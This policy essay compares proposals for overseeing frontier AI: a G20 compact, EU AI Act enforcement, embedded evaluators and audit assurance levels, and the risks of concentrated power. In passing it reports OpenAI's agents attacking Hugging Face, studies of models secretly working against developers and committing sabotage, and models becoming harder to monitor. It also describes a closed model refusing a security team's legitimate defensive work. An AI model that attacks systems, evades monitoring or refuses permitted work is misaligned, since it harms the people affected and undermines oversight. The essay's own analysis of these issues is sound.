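Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a forum of the world's largest economies, in December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027 (International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*).

His model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. He told the UN General Assembly that the G20 had formed small working groups to settle principles, which each country would put into practice at home (ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026)). For AI he wants "a single set of global principles and standards" (quoted in NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*). This requires no treaty or new inspectors, because the leaders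 make a political promise and national authorities carry it out.

The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because in 2008 the main economies already had bank supervisors with the legal powers to apply whatever the working groups agreed. Few countries have anything similar for frontier AI. Britain is putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so for now it would be asking other countries to adopt standards that its own institute cannot impose.

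Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

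The guardrail on independent experts comes closest to verification. Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the experts might be embedded in the laboratories, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He has not yet said who would choose them, what they could see, or what would happen if they found something wrong.

More detail may come from the UK AI Security Institute, which is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. The institute told Burnham in a letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable evidence that they will work on much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Its standards can therefore probably specify how to test a model sooner than which results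 show that it is safe. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This could help Chile more than the wording of the compact, since British specialists could tell its government what a developer's test results do and don't prove.

Burnham needs both the United States and China to approve the compact, and few people know what form it will take, according to a Politico article summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. A senior figure familiar with the talks described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing". According to the article, Burnham would probably avoid any big move in Miami and begin with private talks. He has said that the world cannot wait until the Manchester summit to act.

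The main weakness of coalitions is that requiring both the United States and China to agree lets either of them weaken the compact, while going ahead without them leaves out the two states whose developers matter most. Britain also presents itself as an "honest mediator" while building an AI alliance with Washington to protect critical infrastructure, which China may find hard to overlook.

A coalition without the United States and China could still pool incident reports, test models already on sale, and set common conditions for selling AI in its members' markets. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that more and more middle powers (countries with some economic and diplomatic weight, but far less than either of those two) see the need to cooperate, and that Britain should help them. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. The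 name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the banking crisis.

### The network of safety institutes

States already have one coalition for the technical work, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name a year later. The founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

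The network tries to make test results comparable. In its joint exercises, several institutes run the same tests on the same model and investigate any differences in their results. A British team might find that a model refuses a dangerous request, while a Japanese team finds that it complies. The cause could be the language of the request, the number of attempts, or the way each team scored the answers. Until testers can explain such differences, a company can respond to an unwelcome result by citing a better one from elsewhere.

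The network cannot require access to a model or block its release, and its findings are not binding. US membership connects the network to the country where most of the developers are, but only for as long as the US government chooses to remain a member.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission the legal power that the network lacks. Every company that provides a general-purpose model in the Union must document it for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used to train it.

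The Act places stricter duties on developers of the most advanced models, which it describes as posing *systemic risk*. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Belfield's design for an international agency. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also secure the models and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)).

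Under the Act, developers assess their own risks, so this is not the licensing that Yoshua Bengio asks for. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral have signed the code. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign, but the Act still binds both.

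The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order a developer to correct faults, and restrict a model's access to the European market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover, which would be €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion.

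The unit that would carry out the evaluations had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the unit, and the Commission has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The channel may be valuable because a developer's employees know which tests the company left out of its documents.

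### What the Commission has done with its powers

So far the AI Office has mainly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered model security, independent evaluations, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the Office.

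In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An international body with no legal powers could have sent the same questions, but a company can be fined for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

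A threat of that kind makes a company's answer more credible than a system card, but the answer still comes from the company. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. The Commission does not appear to have taken any of these steps against a general-purpose model by the end of November.

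Four months is too short to call this a failure, because regulators normally ask for documents before they accuse anyone. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The six months end in early February 2027.

### How far the European market reaches

Supporters of regional regulation argue that Europe can influence AI developers even though it hosts few of the leading ones, because foreign companies accept European rules to keep European customers. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect". It could be strong in AI because training a frontier model costs so much that a company would rather sell one model everywhere than build a separate one for Europe. If the company tests that model properly to satisfy the European Commission, customers elsewhere, such as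 Chilean banks, also benefit. A coalition of states could strengthen the effect by setting the same requirements in several markets.

Five large American companies signed the European code, which fits this account, although some of them might have run similar tests anyway. The EU also has less reason than the United States to shield the leading developers, since most of them are not European. But it has Mistral and a policy of reducing its dependence on foreign technology, so an American company might suspect that a penalty was meant to help its European competitors.

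EU regulation benefits other countries unevenly. Chile, for example, might get a better-tested model, but it has no right to read what the developer tells the European Commission. A company can also add safeguards only for European users, or release a model later in Europe than elsewhere. And the Commission has to weigh Trump's threats of retaliation each time it considers a fine.

The EU has the least leverage over models that a company does not sell. Its power over an American developer comes from what the developer offers in Europe, so a company could keep its most capable system for its own research and largely avoid the Act. Such a system could still do harm, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. The Commission could take a model it judged too dangerous off the European market, but the company could keep running it in California.

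## The case for company commitments checked by independent auditors

Supporters of company commitments want developers to write their own safety rules and let independent auditors check that they follow them. This needs no treaty or new law, and parts of it already exist. With a company's agreement, auditors working inside it could examine even models it keeps for its own research.

The argument starts from the fact that most of the people who understand a frontier model well work for the company that trained it, and only that company has the training records and the unreleased versions. A regulator would have to recruit similar people on government salaries, and its rules might be out of date by the time it had written them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of thresholds based on the computing power used in a model's initial training. These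 are now a weaker guide to danger, because a model's abilities depend more than they used to on later training by trial and error and on how long the finished model computes for each question.

A treaty could take years, but a company can revise its own policy in weeks and let outsiders in almost as fast. Anthropic gave six outsiders office space about a month after its chief executive proposed the idea. Outside tests can also lead to safer products. The British and American government institutes have found problems in models before release, and the developers then dealt with those problems, according to Brundage and colleagues. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) accepts that such assessments protect a developer against its own blind spots.

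Careful companies might want audits even if no law required them. A bank choosing between two models could prefer the audited one, and an insurer could charge that model's developer less.

### What a safety framework contains

For now, auditors would mostly check a company against its *safety framework*, its published policy on when a model has become dangerous enough to need more protection. Anthropic says its framework, released in September 2023, was the first, and that more than 16 companies had committed to such plans before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists policies from Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, among others.

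Frameworks differ in detail, but they center on *capability thresholds*. A threshold describes an ability that calls for extra protection, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon. In its framework, the company sets out how it will test for this ability and which safeguards it must have if the model shows it. These might be filters that block dangerous answers, or tighter security to stop thieves from copying the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model.

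The company decides whether its model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a model scores 60 per cent on a test about pathogens, and the company's own biologists score 65. Company staff wrote and ran the test, and they also judge whether 60 per cent amounts to "real help". Typically a safety team makes a recommendation and senior executives decide, knowing what a delay would cost. An auditor who checked only that the test took place would miss the most important judgment, which is whether the result crosses the threshold.

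### The promises of September 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not think voluntary policies are enough. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for mandatory third-party tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to The Decoder. He also wanted a government agency with the power to block or withdraw a model.

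In September he proposed a plan that companies could begin without waiting for Congress. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* set out three steps: outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. An *embedded evaluator* works inside a developer with continuing access to its models, staff and records. Anthropic committed to this first step regardless of what its rivals did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also have embedded evaluators and spoke of "employee-like access".

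On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page accord describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator then checks the monitoring too. An independent board committee receives both sets of reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

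Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that this voluntary accord names no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. The accord leaves the companies to develop standards among themselves. A signatory can therefore choose its own auditor, agree on a narrow audit, and still say that it has met its commitments.

### What the companies have done since

Anthropic announced its main arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can insist on narrowly defined redactions, but METR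 may dispute them publicly.

So far only METR has these terms. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier investigate one narrow question and need the company's permission to publish. The non-profit SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of stationing inspectors permanently in the largest banks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case, because banks get whole teams of examiners and "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Bank examiners also work for the regulator, and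 the bank cannot remove them.

OpenAI began with a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several vulnerabilities, which OpenAI says it has since patched. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators were not free to disclose the redactions, though they expected more openness in future.

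On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | It can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
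| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of trial-and-error training | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi welcomes the agreements but notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That check is central to the case for company commitments. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees at all (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI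 replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. Apollo, for example, says in its own announcement that OpenAI selects the staff Apollo's assessors can speak to.

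### How much an audit would justify believing

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI audits, which would be more demanding than most of these arrangements. Outsiders with deep access to non-public information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. The paper has more than 40 authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Robert Trager. Some of them work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would benefit from a market in audits.

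Auditors would examine the company as a whole, because accurate findings about one model can mislead. Suppose an auditor tests Plover, the invented model from the certification example, and correctly reports that it refuses to help with cyberattacks. The company may still be running a stronger model internally. It may loosen one of Plover's filters a week later, or keep the weights where a thief could copy them and run the model without filters. Auditors would therefore also check how the company uses its computing hardware, since unexplained use could point to a hidden training run. They would also study how the company makes decisions, including who writes the safety documents and under what pressure.

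The paper defines four levels of assurance. The costs are its authors' own rough estimates.

| Level | What auditors see | What a clean result justifies believing | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Several versions of one model, a few internal documents and key staff, usually for some weeks | Standard tests of this system found no glaring problem | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
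| 2. Moderate | Samples of logs, full safety cases, decision records and staff across the company, for months | The company ran the tests it reported and followed its rules in the areas sampled | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Every model, process and decision, with continuous monitoring for years | The company has no large undisclosed training run and is hiding little else of importance | Tampered monitoring equipment, or collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
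| 4. Very high | All this plus tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and laboratory tests of sample chips, by several separate teams | The company is complying even if it has tried hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The first level already exists. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its models might commit sabotage, and the paper counts this among the first such audits. METR read the unredacted report and a draft of an internal review, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. METR had access to far more information than the public did, but all of it came from Anthropic.

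At level 2, auditors repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026. They thought levels 3 and 4 would need heavy investment but might be feasible by early 2027 and late 2027 respectively. An audit certificate at any level should lapse when the company changes something important that the certificate relied on.

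METR's access at Anthropic probably comes closest to level 2. The access is ongoing, as it would be at a higher level, but level 3 auditors could examine anything they wanted, including the model architecture, which METR may not see. Each of OpenAI's four projects covers a small part of what a level 2 audit would cover.

Foreign governments may need more than either company now offers. The paper concedes that when the stakes are very high, even a level 3 audit would not be enough for a very sceptical party convinced that the company would exploit any chance to deceive. China's government could well take that view of an American developer, and the US government of a Chinese one. Level 4, which the paper calls "treaty-grade", is meant for such cases, but the paper says it is not feasible today.

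Another reason the proposal fits China poorly is that it is designed for developers that keep their weights secret, whereas DeepSeek publishes the weights of its leading models. Brundage and colleagues also knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before its release.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Even an auditor with excellent access may report what the client wants to hear. Some of the strongest evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to submit environmental audits to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

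Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment on this system, described in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). They compared the auditors' readings with independent measurements at the same plants and found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, they found that 59 per cent of plants exceeded the limit, while the auditors had reported 7 per cent.

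For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives. They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Duflo and colleagues found that auditors working under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and that the plants then reduced their pollution. Most of the changes were introduced together, so the experiment provides little evidence about which of them helped most.

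### What carries over to AI

The lesson about choosing and paying auditors applies fairly directly to AI developers, which choose their evaluators and in some cases pay them. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and funds the firm's work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. An Accenture team that criticised Anthropic harshly might harm a partnership worth far more to the firm than the audit.

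METR avoids part of the problem by taking no payment for its evaluations, although METR's *Featured Research* says that companies have given it free access to their models. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. But it still depends on developers being willing to give it access to their next models. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published account, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the page.

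A central fund could work for AI too. Brundage and colleagues suggest several funding sources, including insurers and an industry-wide levy, but recommend further research before choosing one. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the companies they audit.

Random assignment would be harder. The experiment covered hundreds of plants, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. According to the paper, a few hundred people specialise in assessing them. A random draw from such a small pool would often send the same team to two rivals, each worried about leaks to the other.

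Repeat visits would be less useful for checking AI audits. Two competent engineers measuring emissions from the same chimney should get similar numbers, which they can compare with a legal limit. No instrument measures whether a model would deceive its users next year. A second team could repeat an AI audit and catch an assessor who had invented results or ignored bad ones, but if the test itself was poor, both teams would reach the same wrong conclusion.

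The fall in pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce. Gujarat's plants sent their audits to a regulator, which could penalise them if an honest report showed violations. An honest report on an AI developer may go to the company, its board and perhaps the public, but in most countries no authority has the power to act on it. More truthful audits might therefore change an AI developer's behaviour much less than they changed the plants' behaviour.

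### From private audits to an international body

An international body could take over the researchers' role in Gujarat. It could collect a levy from developers, accredit audit firms, assign them to companies and send a second team to recheck a sample of their work. That would also help address the question of who audits the auditors, which Desai (2026) raises in *Schellman CEO*, though her own firm sells such audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest a national overseer modelled on the American board that inspects the auditors of listed companies, and several countries could share one.

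Audits would also strengthen jurisdictional certification. If the assessors in the Plover example could read an independent audit of the developer, they might notice that the company had misled the national regulator. But they would need the full report, and under today's contracts outsiders usually get a redacted version. With a redacted report, Chile's government would learn what the auditors had concluded about Plover but could not judge their evidence. Foreign auditors also face legal barriers, since China and the United States restrict the transfer of some AI-related data to other countries.

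European law gives audits some support. The voluntary code of practice under the AI Act requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluation if they can find a qualified assessor.

Elsewhere, most audits depend on the company's continuing consent. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo runs for four months, and OpenAI could decline to renew it just as a new model began to look dangerous. Within about two months, Altman's promise of employee-like access had turned into negotiated lists of documents and staff, and no authority could penalise the company for the difference. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalls watching auditors negotiate small improvements to access that "sounded not even close" to what Altman had promised, according to thezvi. Voluntary commitments also don't constrain a careless developer that never made any. The compulsory tests Amodei called for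 in June would cover such a developer, at least if it were American.

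## The case against leaving decisions to a few firms

Suppose auditors with complete access to the developer of Plover, the invented model from the earlier examples, confirmed everything the company said. The company had honestly and competently estimated a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that someone would use Plover to cause a disaster abroad, and had decided that the benefits justified the risk. Chile's government would have no reason to doubt the company's word, but it could still object that a company in California had accepted the risk on behalf of Chileans.

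People who say they don't trust AI companies may mean that the companies misstate facts, or that companies should not decide which risks to take even if they are truthful. Auditors and inspectors can help establish the facts, but they cannot settle who should decide, because two people who accept the same one-in-a-thousand estimate of a risk may still disagree about whether it is worth taking.

### Who bears the risk

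Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, according to dpa-AFX (2026). He may well mean it, but the pledge leaves Anthropic to judge how much slowing down is necessary and how safe is safe enough. Customers who dislike its judgment can buy from another company. That option doesn't protect people who were never customers, who might include a Chilean whose bank account a criminal empties with the help of an AI model.

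The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that companies decide, among other things, what training data and safeguards to use, who gets access to a model, and when to release it. Private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Bridgetown that power used to move between countries but is now moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons" (dpa-AFX). He had warned in July that the longer governments took to agree on common rules, the less they and their citizens could influence the result (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026).

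Rebecca Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that several large technology companies founded. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) describes the June 2026 G7 meeting, where heads of state met with technology executives while the rest of the world looked on. She proposes a shared body of open science, which would give every government the same facts. That would help countries outside the G7, such as Chile, argue their case, but it would not give them a part in the decisions.

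Sam Altman of OpenAI has made a similar argument against his own industry, telling the Security Council that anyone who claims to be the only trustworthy steward of AI could use that belief "to justify almost anything else" (Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026)). Even an honest company can pose this danger. If it sincerely thinks its rivals are reckless, it has a reason to get ahead of them and then to resist anyone who would slow it down.

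The argument from risk has limits. Chileans also fly in foreign aircraft without having elected the manufacturer's board. But a public authority has approved those aircraft, so an American AI regulator would meet part of the objection, even though Chileans didn't elect it either. At the UN, a government speaks for Chileans, but it may be much more representative than some of the other member governments.

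### Why an honest company may still hurry

In another hypothetical case, three more months of testing would cost a company $2 billion in lost sales and prevent $5 billion of expected damage. If courts and customers would make the company pay for only $500 million of that damage, the extra testing would cost it four times what it saves. Even an honest company with accurate figures could therefore release the model early. If a rival were about to launch a similar product, the company would lose even more sales by waiting.

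Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the UN Panel with Yoshua Bengio, said when its report came out that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits" (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). Whether or not Bengio is right that the companies are racing by choice, they look like poor judges of how fast to go, because either competition prevents them from waiting or they have chosen to rush.

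But taking the decision away from companies would not remove the pressure. The US government also describes AI as a race, and it could approve a model early for fear of falling behind China. Bengio's proposal for compulsory liability insurance addresses the incentive more directly. In the example, a company that had to insure against the whole $5 billion would save money by testing.

### How concentrated AI development is

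The Panel gives two sets of figures for 2025, which show different degrees of concentration.

| What was counted | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models | 59 | 35 | 13 |

A cluster, or AI supercomputer, is a large group of AI chips that work together. The percentages are based on where clusters are located, regardless of who owns or uses them. If an American company builds a cluster in Norway, it counts towards the rest of the world, and a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia adds nothing to China's share. The figures also exclude all smaller clusters and any that their owners have kept secret. The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* presents them as shares of all the AI computing capacity in the world, a claim the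 figures do not support.

The United States leads China five to one in computing power but less than two to one in notable models. Chinese developers may be getting more out of their chips, or using chips abroad. The model count also gives a small but influential model the same weight as a huge one, so it probably understates the American lead at the frontier.

The Panel's figures on the supply chain show how few companies are involved. A different company has at least 80 per cent of the world market in each of three steps: ASML in the Netherlands for the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC in Taiwan for making the chips, and Nvidia in the United States for designing them. The three largest cloud computing companies reportedly have more than 60 per cent of their market, as do the three largest companies selling access to AI models over the internet.

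### What dependence costs other countries

A country that builds its public services on a foreign model can lose access to it, as foreign customers did for 18 days in June 2026. That possibility alone gives the supplier, or the supplier's government, some power over the country. Wider access to computing power would reduce what the Panel calls the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support".

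Dependence also affects safety. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A fraudster in East Africa might use a model to write local-language messages that trick people into sending mobile money. A developer whose filters mostly look for English-language bank fraud could miss this, and the governments concerned could not adjust the filters themselves.

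McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that the UN is making such dependence worse. According to McNeil, the Panel criticises the concentration of AI in a few companies while promoting a rapid spread of AI that only those companies can supply. Poorer countries need data centres and expertise, so the UN encourages them to attract private investment. But a local company that builds a data centre may still use Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models, which would leave the country with more AI within its borders but little more control over it.

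McNeil makes the same criticism of Guterres's proposed Global Fund on AI. If the large technology companies contribute computing time, models and training, he argues, the fund will introduce new customers to their products. He thinks the UN treats exclusion from the AI economy as the problem and fails to recommend reforms that would redistribute control over the chips, data and models.

Part of this criticism is unfair to the Panel, whose mandate forbids it to prescribe policy. Countries that avoided the dominant suppliers would also lose benefits, at least until someone built an alternative. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in Bridgetown that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but should spread more quickly, especially in poorer countries (dpa-AFX). Microsoft would profit from faster adoption, but many governments in those countries want it too.

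McNeil's argument matters for oversight because states that depend on a company are timid about overseeing it. A government whose hospitals run on a company's donated computing time would have a reason to vote against penalising that company. The UN would have a similar conflict of interest if it inspected developers while one of its funds relied on their gifts. Keeping the inspection budget separate from that fund would help, but governments would still be reluctant to penalise companies they depend on.

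### How companies could bend the rules

*Regulatory capture* occurs when regulation shifts towards the interests of the firms it is meant to control. It can happen without bribery or even bad faith. Most governments lack experts on frontier models, so they ask the companies what is feasible, and the companies describe what they already do.

A rule can also harm competitors without naming them. Suppose a law requires every developer to be able to monitor its model's users and switch the model off. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can comply easily, but one that publishes its model's weights cannot, because it has no control over the copies people download. Audit rules have a similar but milder effect. OpenAI could easily afford a $1 million audit, but a university laboratory might not be able to.

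*« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026), published by the French open-source software site Goodtech, accuses the makers of closed models of invoking existential catastrophe to obtain strict rules that would ban open code. But Amodei asked the Security Council for common testing standards, which need not exclude open models, and the ban he suggested there, according to dpa-AFX, was on using AI to make biological weapons.

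The leading companies have asked for public rules, which is some evidence against the accusation. The government agency that Amodei called for in June could block Anthropic's own models. Altman told the Council that AI systems could "concentrate power in too few hands". But a company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer the version that suits it best. A rule that helps large developers may also be right, if the danger it addresses is real.

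A rule is better judged by its details than by its supporters' motives. The European thresholds based on computing power, for example, put the heaviest duties on the developers of the largest models and spare most small ones. A standard that the leading developers wrote among themselves, as the White House accord allows, deserves more suspicion, as do voluntary principles that later become compulsory. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and President Emmanuel Macron of France wants to make market access conditional on agreeing to its principles, according to dpa-AFX. Any company that helped draft such principles would help set the terms on which its competitors could sell.

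### Open models as a remedy

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council, "The biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*). By asymmetry he means that attackers may have better AI than defenders, a handful of companies may have better AI than everyone else, and one or two countries may have better AI than all the others. His remedy is open models, which anyone can download, run and adapt.

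His main evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked his company. His security team first tried a closed American model, but its safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, and it refused to help. The team then used Nvidia's version of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said (ECNS's *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals* (2026)).

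The episode shows that a closed model can fail a legitimate user in an emergency, but not that open models favour defenders overall. GLM-5.2 may not have been able to distinguish defenders from attackers either, and a criminal could have used it just as freely. The developer of a closed model could fix much of the problem by giving vetted security teams a less restricted version, although the developer would then decide who counted as a defender.

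Delangue also has a commercial interest, since his company's business is hosting open models. Nvidia, which has bought Hugging Face, sells the chips that most of these models run on. A country that used open models would not have to depend on OpenAI or Anthropic, but it would probably still buy its chips from Nvidia.

An open model has advantages for a country with little bargaining power. The Panel notes that sensitive data can stay in the country and that the producer cannot revoke access. Chile's specialists could also test the model and study its internal workings without asking the developer. They still could not check what the company did during training or what stronger models it kept for itself.

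The drawback of open models is that nobody can recall them. Users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and its developer can neither see what they do with it nor stop them. The Panel rates the ability of open-weight developers to limit misuse as "almost none". It gives developers of closed models the highest rating, but adds that even their ability to limit misuse is currently insufficient.

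If international inspectors found that a closed model could help someone make a biological weapon, they could ask its host state to have it withdrawn. If the model were open, the finding would come too late, so any useful check would have to happen before release. Governments might therefore welcome open models below some level of danger and require approval above it. That would leave Delangue's asymmetry in place for the most powerful models, which concern him most.

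### The power of the overseer

Concentration makes inspection easier, since inspectors could plausibly visit a dozen developers and their largest data centres, but not ten thousand. Belfield's proposal for a joint project at a few heavily guarded sites takes this reasoning furthest. But these few developers are also the hardest to compel, because a company that half the world's banks depend on can resist a penalty that would ruin a smaller company.

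A global overseer could become too powerful. An agency that decided which models anyone could train would have a veto over much of the technology. If it made a mistake or a group of governments took control of it, developers could not turn to another jurisdiction. Altman's warning about self-appointed stewards applies to such an agency as much as to a company. UN votes are also a rough measure of what people want, because Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, and some of the governments voting have never faced a free election.

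When the Security Council debated AI in September 2025, speakers differed over whether to centralise its governance or leave it to national frameworks (CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*). Dividing the work could combine parts of both approaches. An international agency could check whether a developer's claims were true and publish its findings, while each government decided what to allow in its own market. Chile could refuse to admit Plover based on the agency's report, while another country admitted it. Such an agency would hold much less power than one that issued licences.

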